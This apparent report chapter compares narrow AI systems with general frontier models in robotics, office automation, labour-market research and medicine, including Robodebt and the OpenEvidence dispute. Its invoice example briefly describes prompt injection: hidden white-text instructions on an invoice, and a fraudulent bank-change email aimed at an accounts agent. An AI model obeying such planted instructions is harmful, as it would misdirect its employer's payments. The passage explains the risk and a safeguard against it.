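A welding robot has no connection with frontier AI, and a driverless car can be a narrow system. But since about 2023, robot developers have increasingly started from general models already trained on pictures and language, so automating physical work may no longer stay far from the frontier.

In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, a model trained on text and images from the web and then on recordings of a robot arm at work. The developers divided each part of a movement, such as how far to move the hand to the left, into 256 steps and gave each step its own token, so the model could produce movements the same way it produced sentences. Given a camera image and the instruction to pick up an extinct animal, it picked up a toy dinosaur, although no recording had taught it to do that. In situations outside the robot's training data, RT-2 succeeded 62%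 of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training.

The general knowledge was decisive, which is a problem for anyone hoping to build such a robot from narrow data alone. A robot tidying an unfamiliar kitchen needs everyday knowledge, such as what a dishwasher is for, and it is much easier to take this from an existing model than to teach it through thousands of hours of robot recordings.

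How much such a robot contributes to frontier development depends on whose model it uses. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, built its first robot model, π0, on a three-billion-parameter Google model that anyone can download. It pays Google no fees, and the spillover to frontier development is probably very small. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics on its own Gemini 2.0 in 2025. It could use what it learns from robots about space and movement in later Gemini models, and a market for robots would give it another reason to train them. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

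Driverless cars are also starting to draw on general models. Waymo said in December 2025 that its driving software included a component trained with the help of Gemini to handle unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road. Waymo's product is still only a taxi service, but it now benefits from progress in general models.

Routine tasks in the economists' sense are the least likely to shift to general models. At a success rate of 99%, a factory robot that makes 5,000 welds a day would spoil 50 of them, and a conventional program that repeats the same movement can do far better. General models are more useful where the surroundings keep changing, as in homes, hotels and building sites. A company that wants to automate physical work without general models will find it easiest where it can control the surroundings, such as in a warehouse with marked floors and standard boxes.

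## Software that takes over routine office work

An office can control its surroundings much as a warehouse does, by making everyone use the same form. If the forms are identical, a program can process them without machine learning. Cases that don't fit the form are harder, and some companies now give those to a general-purpose AI model.

### One invoice, three methods

Suppose an accounts office receives an invoice from a paper supplier for 40 boxes at $25 each. With 20% tax, the total is $1,200. The office ordered 40 boxes, but the warehouse recorded only 36 on delivery, so the office should pay $1,080.

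The oldest method is a script that follows fixed rules. It opens the attachment, copies whatever appears in the bottom right corner, looks up the order, and pays if the two amounts match. Here they match, so the office overpays by $120 unless a programmer has added a rule for short deliveries. The script also fails if the supplier redesigns its invoice and puts a phone number in that corner, but this does less harm because the amounts no longer match and the invoice goes to a clerk. A script repeats its mistakes exactly, so they are easy to fix once someone finds them, but one mistake can affect thousands of cases before then.

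A narrow extraction model can handle the new layout. Its developers train it on thousands of invoices where clerks have marked fields such as the supplier, date and total. For each item on a new page, the model uses the text, its position and its neighbours to estimate the probability of each label. It might give "1,200.00" a 97% probability of being the total and "1,000.00" a 2% probability. If the best candidate scores below a threshold such as 95%, the office can send the invoice to a clerk.

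Each answer is right or wrong, so the office can measure the error rate. If the model reads six fields and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, then

share of invoices with no mistakes = 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94

About 59 invoices in 1,000 would contain at least one mistake. Simple checks, such as whether the subtotal and tax add up to the total, catch some of these mistakes. But even if the model reads the paper supplier's invoice perfectly, the office still overpays, because nothing on it shows that boxes were missing.

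A general agent can handle the whole case. The office gives a language model access to its email, orders and delivery records. The agent finds the delivery record, works out that four boxes are missing, holds the payment and drafts a request for a $120 credit, all without a specific rule for short deliveries. But nobody can list in advance everything it might do. It might match the invoice to the wrong delivery, or act on a fraudulent email saying that the supplier has changed its bank account. A criminal can also hide instructions to the model in white text on the invoice, where a clerk would not see them. The office can limit the damage by not letting the agent send payments itself.

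The script needs nothing from frontier developers, and the extraction model needs at most a small open language model as a starting point. The agent needs a general model, which the office will usually rent. Suppose the rental costs 10 cents per invoice and the office receives 100,000 invoices a year. If the agent handles them all, the office pays $10,000, of which about $4,000 goes to frontier research at the earlier estimate of 40 cents per dollar. If the script and the extraction model process 90% of the invoices first, that contribution falls to about $400. The agent then handles only the unusual invoices, where a clerk most needs to check its work.

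### Robodebt

A script can be unsafe even if it has no connection with frontier AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019) used arithmetic simple enough for a spreadsheet. Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the government often had only annual income figures from the tax office. It divided a person's annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported, the government demanded money back.

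Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earned nothing and correctly claimed benefits of A$550 a fortnight. Her annual income was A$26,000, so her average was A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, in which she loses 60 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100,

false debt per fortnight = 0.6 × (1,000 − 100) = A$540

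Over 13 fortnights, the scheme would have claimed A$7,020 from someone who owed nothing. Averaging works only for people with steady incomes, which people who move on and off benefits rarely have.

Officials had used averages before, but staff usually checked with employers first. Robodebt dropped most of these checks and left recipients to disprove their debts, often with payslips from years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

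According to Australia's Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected around A$750 million of it. Two mothers told a Royal Commission that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that a department's own lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging had no proper legal basis. The government repaid the money and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Ministers had expected savings in the billions, but the commission put the net cost at about A$565 million.

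A more capable model would probably not have prevented this, because an agent with the same instructions could have sent the same letters. Officials could have measured how often the rule was wrong by testing it on old cases for which they already had the payslips. They could also have required a person to confirm each debt. From 2017, tribunal members ruled against individual debts, but the department did not appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished and the scheme continued.

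### A call centre and a recruitment firm

Most research on office AI concerns the people who work with it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers who answered technical questions by chat. Their employer introduced an assistant, built on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies for workers to send, edit or ignore. About 1,300 people received the tool, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*.

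The company gave the assistant to different workers in different months, so the researchers could compare workers who had just received it with those still waiting. If the first group went from 2.0 to 2.4 solved problems an hour while the waiting group went from 2.0 to 2.1, the researchers would assume that the first group would also have gained 0.1 without the assistant. They would attribute the remaining 0.3, or 15% of the starting rate, to the assistant.

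That was also the study's actual average gain. Novices gained far more, 34% in the 2023 version of *Generative AI at Work*. The most experienced workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so it seems to have passed the best workers' habits on to beginners. During outages, people who had used the software still worked faster than before they had it, which suggests they had learned something themselves. The study's main weakness is that the company mostly did not choose at random who got the tool first. If managers favoured teams that were already improving, the estimate is too high.

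In a trial of more ordinary office work, Eleanor Dillon and colleagues (2025) randomly chose which of 7,137 workers at 66 firms would get an AI tool for email, meetings and documents. Like the medical scribes, the tool saved time without changing the job much. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers found no change in the amount or mix of work that people did.

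In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested something closer to full replacement. They randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer-service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

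Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job, and 17% more likely to be in it after 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. These figures are based on all applicants. Among those who started the job, people were about equally likely to stay for 30 days whichever interview they had (1.17 / 1.18 ≈ 0.99). The AI seems to have helped recruiters recognise more suitable people by drawing out more relevant information.

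The trial does not show that AI interviews create jobs. If the employers had a fixed number of vacancies, some of the extra offers would otherwise have gone to other applicants. Time savings are also uncertain. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, and that technical faults disrupted about 7% of them. Still, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

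The result also depends on people having made the decisions. Avery, Ip and colleagues note in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026) that employers now widely use AI to assess recorded answers as well. A system that scores applicants could reject thousands for the same bad reason.

### How researchers measure exposure

A 15% rise in productivity might lead a call centre to employ fewer people or to win more customers. Predictions of AI's economic effects differ enormously, and *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) contrasts two of them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects it to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade.

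To look for effects on jobs, researchers usually begin with a measure of exposure. A common one comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who took the official list of tasks for each American occupation. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise:

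exposure = (tasks scoring 1 + 0.5 × tasks scoring 0.5) ÷ all tasks

If an accounts clerk has ten tasks, of which four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, the job's exposure is 0.6. This score measures what a model could speed up, not whether the clerk's employer uses one or whether faster work means fewer clerks.

### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applied this measure to American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest.

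0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

The decline was concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's records of Claude use, people hand tasks over to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly work through a problem with it. This difference fits the idea that AI is responsible, as does the finding that the gap remains when technology firms are excluded. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in these payrolls than in national surveys. Employment in some of the occupations was also on a different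 path before ChatGPT's release. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not estimate how much of the gap AI caused.

### Denmark, France and Canada

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, first published in 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard asked 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations whether they used AI, and linked the answers to official records of their pay and hours. They compared users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived, and found no effect on pay or hours. Their 2026 update rules out average effects larger than 2% by December 2024, even for people who used chatbots every day.

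Young people's employment in exposed jobs fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. In the United States, however, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found from the résumés of 62 million workers that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, while senior employment hardly changed. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to build AI into the business, which is a bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot. Firms that place such advertisements may also be reorganising for other reasons.

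In October 2026, the Banque de France published *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues of permanent contracts for people aged 21 to 29. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that hires had fallen since November 2022 by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. Departures had also fallen, by 23% and 6% respectively. An exposed occupation that once had 100 hires and 100 departures a year would now have 72 hires and 77 departures, a net loss of five people a year. Part of the fall in hiring may reflect fewer people leaving, which creates fewer vacancies to fill. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

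The best reason to doubt that AI explains most of young people's difficulties comes from Canada. In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was behind the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. *The Weakest Link*, another Canadian study, points to a sharp fall in vacancies for jobs such as cashier and shelf stocker, which language models can't do. However, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people were having more trouble getting into occupations highly exposed to AI, although workers already in those occupations were not losing or leaving their jobs unusually often.

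| Country | What the researchers compared | Latest data | Sign of harm to young workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | Yes |
| United States | Firms that adopted generative AI and firms that did not | 2025 | Yes |
| Denmark | Workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not | December 2024 | No |
| France | More and less exposed occupations | March 2026 | Yes, in hiring |

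### Why the results differ

The Danish data end before companies had capable office agents, so they don't cover the agents' effects. Studies that compare occupations also pick up other changes in those occupations, such as the end of a hiring boom in software. Comparing firms avoids much of this problem but misses effects that reach every firm. For example, if a company that doesn't use AI stops training juniors because it expects to need fewer of them, the Danish method would not count this as an effect of AI.

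Swedish researchers reduced the first problem by comparing occupations within the same employer. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that, in records up to June 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6.5% in occupations exposed to AI relative to other occupations. The researchers attribute the general fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

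Some of the findings are compatible. If firms keep their staff but hire fewer beginners, existing workers' pay and hours hardly change, as in Denmark, while young people struggle to get hired, as in the United States. German car factories adjusted to robots in much the same way. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. The cause is indeed uncertain, but this view is perhaps too dismissive now that similar patterns have appeared in several countries. AI has probably made it harder for beginners to enter some office jobs, though nobody can yet say with confidence by how much.

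*How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) offers another hint about office work. It studied French firms that adopted AI before ChatGPT, when most business systems were narrow. Employment and sales generally rose afterwards, but employment fell where firms used AI for administrative processes. A firm that gets better at making things can sell more of them, but processing invoices faster does not give it more to process.

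### Who gains

Suppose an accounts office employs ten clerks at $40,000 each, and new software lets six of them do all the work. The office saves $160,000 a year in wages. If the software costs $60,000 a year, $100,000 is left for the owners, the customers or the remaining clerks. If it costs $150,000, four people lose their jobs for a gain of $10,000. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies "so-so" when, as in the second case, they displace people without making anyone much better off.

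Customers gain if competition forces the firm to cut its prices. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed French firms with at least 20 employees and found that 67% used generative AI, but only 31% of those users had seen productivity gains. Over the next three years, the firms expect larger gains and slightly fewer jobs, but no significant fall in their prices. If the firms are right, most of the benefit will go to owners and perhaps to software sellers. These are only forecasts, and competition may force firms to cut prices even if they don't plan to.

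Workers have gained less in pay than in other ways. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other work tasks, and their earnings did not rise on average. A minority who moved to a new occupation did better. In the call centre, beginners benefited most and the best workers least, although the assistant had learned partly from the best workers' conversations. Customers were also in a better mood, and fewer staff left.

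The losses may also fall more heavily on women. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that women hold nearly 63% of the 4.5 million jobs in France most exposed to AI, compared with 49.5% of all jobs. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff are the most exposed.

### What would make it ethical

Defenders of office automation often point out that few people would copy figures from one screen to another unless they were paid to. The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), arguing that paid work is bad for most people and that society should welcome its decline. His view is easier to accept if displaced clerks still have an income. But Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog argued in 2016 that work also provides goods such as community, recognition and the chance to contribute to society, which a monthly payment would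 not replace.

In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson argued that machines that imitate people weaken workers' bargaining power, while machines that help people do new things let workers keep it. The American payroll data are consistent with this, but the distinction is hard to apply to a single office, where software that lets six clerks do the work of ten both helps those six and replaces the other four.

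Neither argument covers the people Robodebt hurt most, who were not the staff whose work it replaced. Anyone who automates decisions about benefits, loans or jobs should be able to show how often the system is wrong. They should also let affected people challenge a decision before having to pay, and have a person hear the challenge. A system can meet these conditions whether it runs on a fixed rule or a frontier model.

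The kindest way for the accounts office to go from ten clerks to six is to wait for four to retire or leave. Nobody is laid off, and the remaining staff may be glad to give up the dullest part of their work. But the four younger people who would have replaced those clerks miss out on jobs, and they had no say in the decision because they never worked there.

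## Whether narrow systems can compete with general models

An accounts office could process most of its invoices with a script and a narrow extraction model, and use a general agent for the rest. But it may well give everything to the agent, because one product is easier to buy and maintain than three. If most organisations do the same, narrow systems could lose their market even for tasks they do well.

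### Why general systems might win

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known technical argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but methods that could use more computing power eventually did much better.

Sutton's lesson favours general methods, but a general method can produce a narrow system. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, without human advice, and the resulting system could only play chess. The lesson counts against narrow systems only if the best way to use more computing power is to train one model on everything. For language, that has mostly been true, because the web holds far more text than any hospital and some of what a model learns from other subjects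 helps with medicine.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a reply to proposals like Karnofsky's, that agents have an economic advantage because a tool has to wait for a person to act on its output. For example, an advertiser bidding for space on a web page has a fraction of a second, so a firm whose software places the bids will beat one whose software only suggests them. Branwen added that agents should also become more capable than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations are worth doing.

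This argument supports autonomy but not generality. A driverless car, for example, is autonomous but narrow. An agent that handles an office inbox needs a general model because it must deal with whatever arrives, so demand for agents in office work also increases demand for general models.

Cost matters too. Suppose a supplier wants to automate a new hospital task. A narrow model would cost $500,000 to develop and almost nothing to run. Adapting a general model would cost only $20,000, because its developer spreads the cost of training over millions of customers, but each use would cost 10 cents.

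uses before the narrow model is cheaper = ($500,000 − $20,000) ÷ $0.10 = 4.8 million

Most tasks are rare, and a general model is cheaper for those, but a task that comes up millions of times a year can justify the cost of building a separate model.

### The lesson of BloombergGPT

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, on 569 billion tokens, about half of them from financial documents. Training took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with GPT-4, which had no special financial training. GPT-4 did much better on questions that required calculations from company reports. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people, places and organisations, but a far older and simpler method, trained only on that task, did better than both.

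The comparison that people often cite as a defeat for specialisation was between two general language models. One was trained on more financial text, and the other probably used about 100 times as much training compute. The comparison also included one narrow system, which did best on the only task it could do.

Medicine is a similar case. Google had fine-tuned its Med-PaLM models to answer medical questions. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that GPT-4 later reached 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, without any medical fine-tuning. It used a method called Medprompt, which shows the model similar questions with worked answers, prompts it to reason in steps, and takes a vote over several attempts with the answer options in different orders.

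### Medical language models since 2025

Most recent comparisons test general models against versions fine-tuned on medical text. These versions are specialised but not narrow, since they can still write a letter or summarise a contract.

General models have usually beaten specialised ones on text. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark based on real clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts, partly because their makers had started from outdated models and partly because they had trained them mainly on research papers, which read very differently from hospital notes. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports a similar result, but warns that this doesn't prove medical fine-tuning useless, because the models also differed in age and size.

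A fairer test compares a specialised model with the model it came from. Google built MedGemma, which anyone can download, from its general model Gemma 3. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares MedGemma with Gemma 3 and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's strongest model when MedGemma came out in 2025. The scores run from 0 to 100. Most are percentages of correct answers, but the chest X-ray score combines missed findings and false alarms.

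| Test | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing-exam questions | 86.2 | 74.9 | 93.9 |
| Harder specialist questions | 25.7 | 15.7 | 43.1 |
| Skin photographs | 71.7 | 66.9 | 81.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 49.9 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| Tissue slides | 71.6 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Retinal images | 75.3 | 20.3 | 27.7 |

Specialisation improved results on every test. MedGemma still trailed the larger model on text and skin images, but it was well ahead on X-rays and on images of tissue and retinas. The tissue and retina results somewhat overstate its advantage, because its training data included other images from the same collections. The X-rays came from a collection that was not used in its training. Google made all three models, so it had no obvious reason to favour the small one over its flagship. The smallest MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters, cost about 1/500 as much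 to run as the most expensive model in the study.

Newer general models have set a higher standard for narrow systems that work with text. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 medical questions. The best model scored 94.7% on the licensing-exam questions, compared with 87% for human experts, but it scored below experts on another set. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, still beat two much larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3.

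Whether a narrow model can compete also depends on the kind of question. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. It beat nearly all the general models at assigning specific diagnoses but scored 81.7% on writing management plans, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.2%. A diagnosis comes from a fixed list, whereas a good management plan depends on the patient's circumstances, which vary widely.

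A hospital that wants to avoid frontier models can use a cheaper general model instead of a medical one. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten general models on the records of 300 patients from a large public hospital in South Africa. The models' average diagnostic performance was very similar, although the most expensive cost 50 times as much per case as the cheapest.

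### The dispute over OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is a language-model product trained on medical literature, and its maker estimates that 40% of American doctors use it. Two studies in June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether it beats general models.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. General models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed two competing medical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The researchers used 500 benchmark questions, with AI models as graders, and then 100 real questions from doctors, with 12 doctors as graders. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the general models had already seen the benchmark answers and that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had once asked the company for access to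 build a competing product. Oermann stands by the study.

The second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), asked 149 doctors to compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each answer. On accuracy, doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and rated the rest about equal. OpenEvidence's leads over Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller but still clear.

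The researchers had no ties to OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey, and only about 1% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed it. Answer length also affected the ratings. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

The source of the questions may best explain the conflict. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence's users, and note that the NYU questions came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. In each study, the kind of system that doctors had chosen for those questions did better. When Feng and colleagues used questions from OpenAI's HealthBench, OpenEvidence's overall lead on accuracy fell from 25 percentage points to 14. Adam Rodman, a doctor who runs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model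 for a second opinion on a difficult case.

A third comparison was closer. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a clinical system called Doctorina in 150 simulated consultations in Polish. Its first diagnosis was right in 82% of them, compared with 57% for eight doctors. The general model Kimi K3 came next after Doctorina on diagnosis, and Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than Doctorina on tests and treatment.

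These studies suggest that a system carefully engineered for one group of users can match or beat a general chatbot. That is good news for companies that build applications, but it is little evidence about narrow models, because all the systems studied handle ordinary language. None of the studies measured whether patients did better.

### Where narrow models still win

Narrow models do best on images and on tasks that depend on an organisation's own data. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5 was far less accurate than specialised models at reading mammograms. On one set of images, it correctly judged whether a growth was malignant 52.8% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a specialised model. On another, it chose the right category on radiologists' standard scale 36.9% of the time, compared with 90.6%. The specialised models' figures come from their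 own papers, so the test conditions may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

General models are improving quickly. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that a GPT-4 model from 2023 scored 45% on that exam and that seeing the images didn't help it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70% in early 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro reached the standard of a qualified radiologist later that year. But GPT-5.1 still got no significant benefit from the images. The exam also differs from screening, where a reader has to find a handful of cancers among a thousand scans. Even so, narrow image readers may not stay more accurate than general models for long.

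General models already outperform some narrow systems on written medical records. *ClinicRealm* (2024, later updated with newer models) tested predictions of death and readmission from clinical notes. General models such as DeepSeek-R1, with no training for the task, clearly beat older and smaller language models fine-tuned for it.

Training on the right data can reverse this. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 100 million parameters that learned to sort patients' requests at one online hospital. It beat a general model and a medical one, each about 70 times larger, because the right category depended on the hospital's own administrative rules. The larger models had not been trained on those rules, and the researchers did not test a frontier model. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), researchers trained an open general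 model to predict what would happen next from a patient's notes up to a certain date, using the later notes as the answer. The trained model slightly outperformed GPT-5.

Narrow systems' advantage in running costs is much larger and should last longer. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) estimates that a language-model agent cost $0.099 per patient assessed and conventional machine learning cost $0.00000018, about 550,000 times less. Neither amount matters for one assessment, but Epic's sepsis model scored the typical Michigan patient 93 times. At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would need 930,000 scores, which would cost about $92,000 with the agent and 17 cents with the conventional model, not counting staff or software.

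That hospital alone would take about five years to reach the 4.8 million uses at which a $500,000 narrow model pays for itself. At the same rate per hospital, the 731 hospitals using Epic's second version would reach that number together in three days. Cheaper language models would narrow the cost gap but could hardly close it.

### Proposals for a specialised future

Two papers from early 2026 argue that specialised systems should be the main direction for AI. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes "domain-specific superintelligence", meaning small language models that are each better than any human in one field.

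Their method starts from a knowledge graph, a list of facts in the form of two things and the relation between them. A medical graph might contain these three:

- metformin → treats → type 2 diabetes
- type 2 diabetes → can damage → the kidneys
- the kidneys → remove from the body → metformin

Software can combine these facts into a question about why a doctor might reduce a diabetic patient's metformin, along with the chain of reasoning that leads to the answer. The researchers generate thousands of such questions and fine-tune a small model on them. In further training, they can reward the model for following the right reasoning as well as for reaching the right answer.

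*Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025), earlier work from the same Princeton group, describes QwQ-Med-3, a 32-billion-parameter medical model trained on 24,000 of these questions. The model beat larger general models in all 15 areas of medicine on a test of 3,675 questions. Belova and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions, despite being trained only on shorter chains of facts.

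This is evidence that well-structured training data can make up for a large difference in model size. But the group wrote its own test for QwQ-Med-3, and its questions suit a model trained to link medical facts, while real patients' problems aren't laid out as chains of facts. QwQ-Med-3 is also a fine-tuned version of QwQ-32B, a general model from Alibaba, so its success depended on the broad training that the proposal is meant to make unnecessary.

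The larger part of Belova and colleagues' proposal, "societies" of specialist models, remains untested. A coordinating model would split up a request, send the parts to models for, say, kidney disease and pharmacology, and check the combined answer. They expect this to use much less energy than one giant model, and to let a hospital replace one specialist model without retraining the rest.

They also expect the society to approach the breadth of AGI as people add specialists, and they describe a version that runs scientific experiments in a continuous loop without human intervention. A society that could write software, design molecules and act by itself would raise most of the concerns that lead people to avoid frontier models, even if each of its parts were small.

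Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural networks, make a more theoretical case for specialized systems in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that even human intelligence is not general. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer program beats him easily. They also argue that, with limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task should beat one that divides its effort among many, so one AI should not be expected to handle both protein folding and laundry folding.

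Some proponents of narrow systems accept Sutton's lesson and agree that with more computing power, developers need to build in less knowledge about proteins. But they think a system still gains from working only on proteins, and their main example is AlphaFold.

Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. That average includes countless problems with no pattern. Real tasks have a lot in common, and learning one often helps with another, as in Michaud and colleagues' puzzles, where networks learned a hard task only after easier ones. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, but their paper contains none of the experiments needed to determine how much specialisation helps.

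They also repeat LeCun's argument that language models become unreliable over long outputs. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, then

probability that *n* tokens are all right = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, a 10,000-token answer will be entirely right about once in 22,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never notices and corrects one. The second assumption is false for models that check their own work. If it were true, the long proofs they produced in 2026 would have been practically impossible.

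Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and at useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This is specialisation in a very unusual sense. Aguirre counts adaptability as part of generality. A system that could quickly become superhuman at anything would be more general than any current model, and building it would be frontier capability work.

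### Is Microsoft's medical superintelligence narrow?

Microsoft also describes its medical AI as specialised. In 2025 it described a "path to medical superintelligence" and presented a system called MAI-DxO. Microsoft tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to ask questions and order tests, each with a price, before giving a diagnosis.

MAI-DxO has a language model play five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who tracks the cost. With OpenAI's o3, a general model, it diagnosed 80% of cases correctly at a cost of about $2,400 per case. By itself, o3 diagnosed 79% correctly at about $7,850 per case. Experienced doctors averaged 20% at about $2,960, though they worked without colleagues, reference books or the internet.

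The medical part of the system therefore saved a lot of money, but nearly all the diagnostic ability came from o3. MAI-DxO also works with general models from other developers. Like OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, it is a specialised application of a general model, and it improves when developers build stronger general models.

### What people would give up

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's benefits if we never build AGI or superintelligence. He writes that people have barely begun to use the models they already have, and that many of the most capable systems are narrow. He also argues that scientists who want faster progress in medicine or physics need better tools rather than machines that replace them.

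He also argues for waiting because losing control of AGI by rushing would be irreversible. If AGI has some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, people can still get it later, once they know how to build AGI safely. He concedes that cures would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost".

Aguirre would keep general models that fall short of AGI, so his claim doesn't apply to people who want to rely on narrow systems alone. They would give up more than he would, including medical scribes and tools like AI Consult.

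His claim has also become harder to defend. He wrote that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI physicist because "we have those!" In October 2026, *TheoPhysEval*, by Chandra and colleagues, reported that GPT-6 Astra had correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to a day. There are few such experts, and a day of their work costs far more than the model's answers, which averaged less than $3 each.

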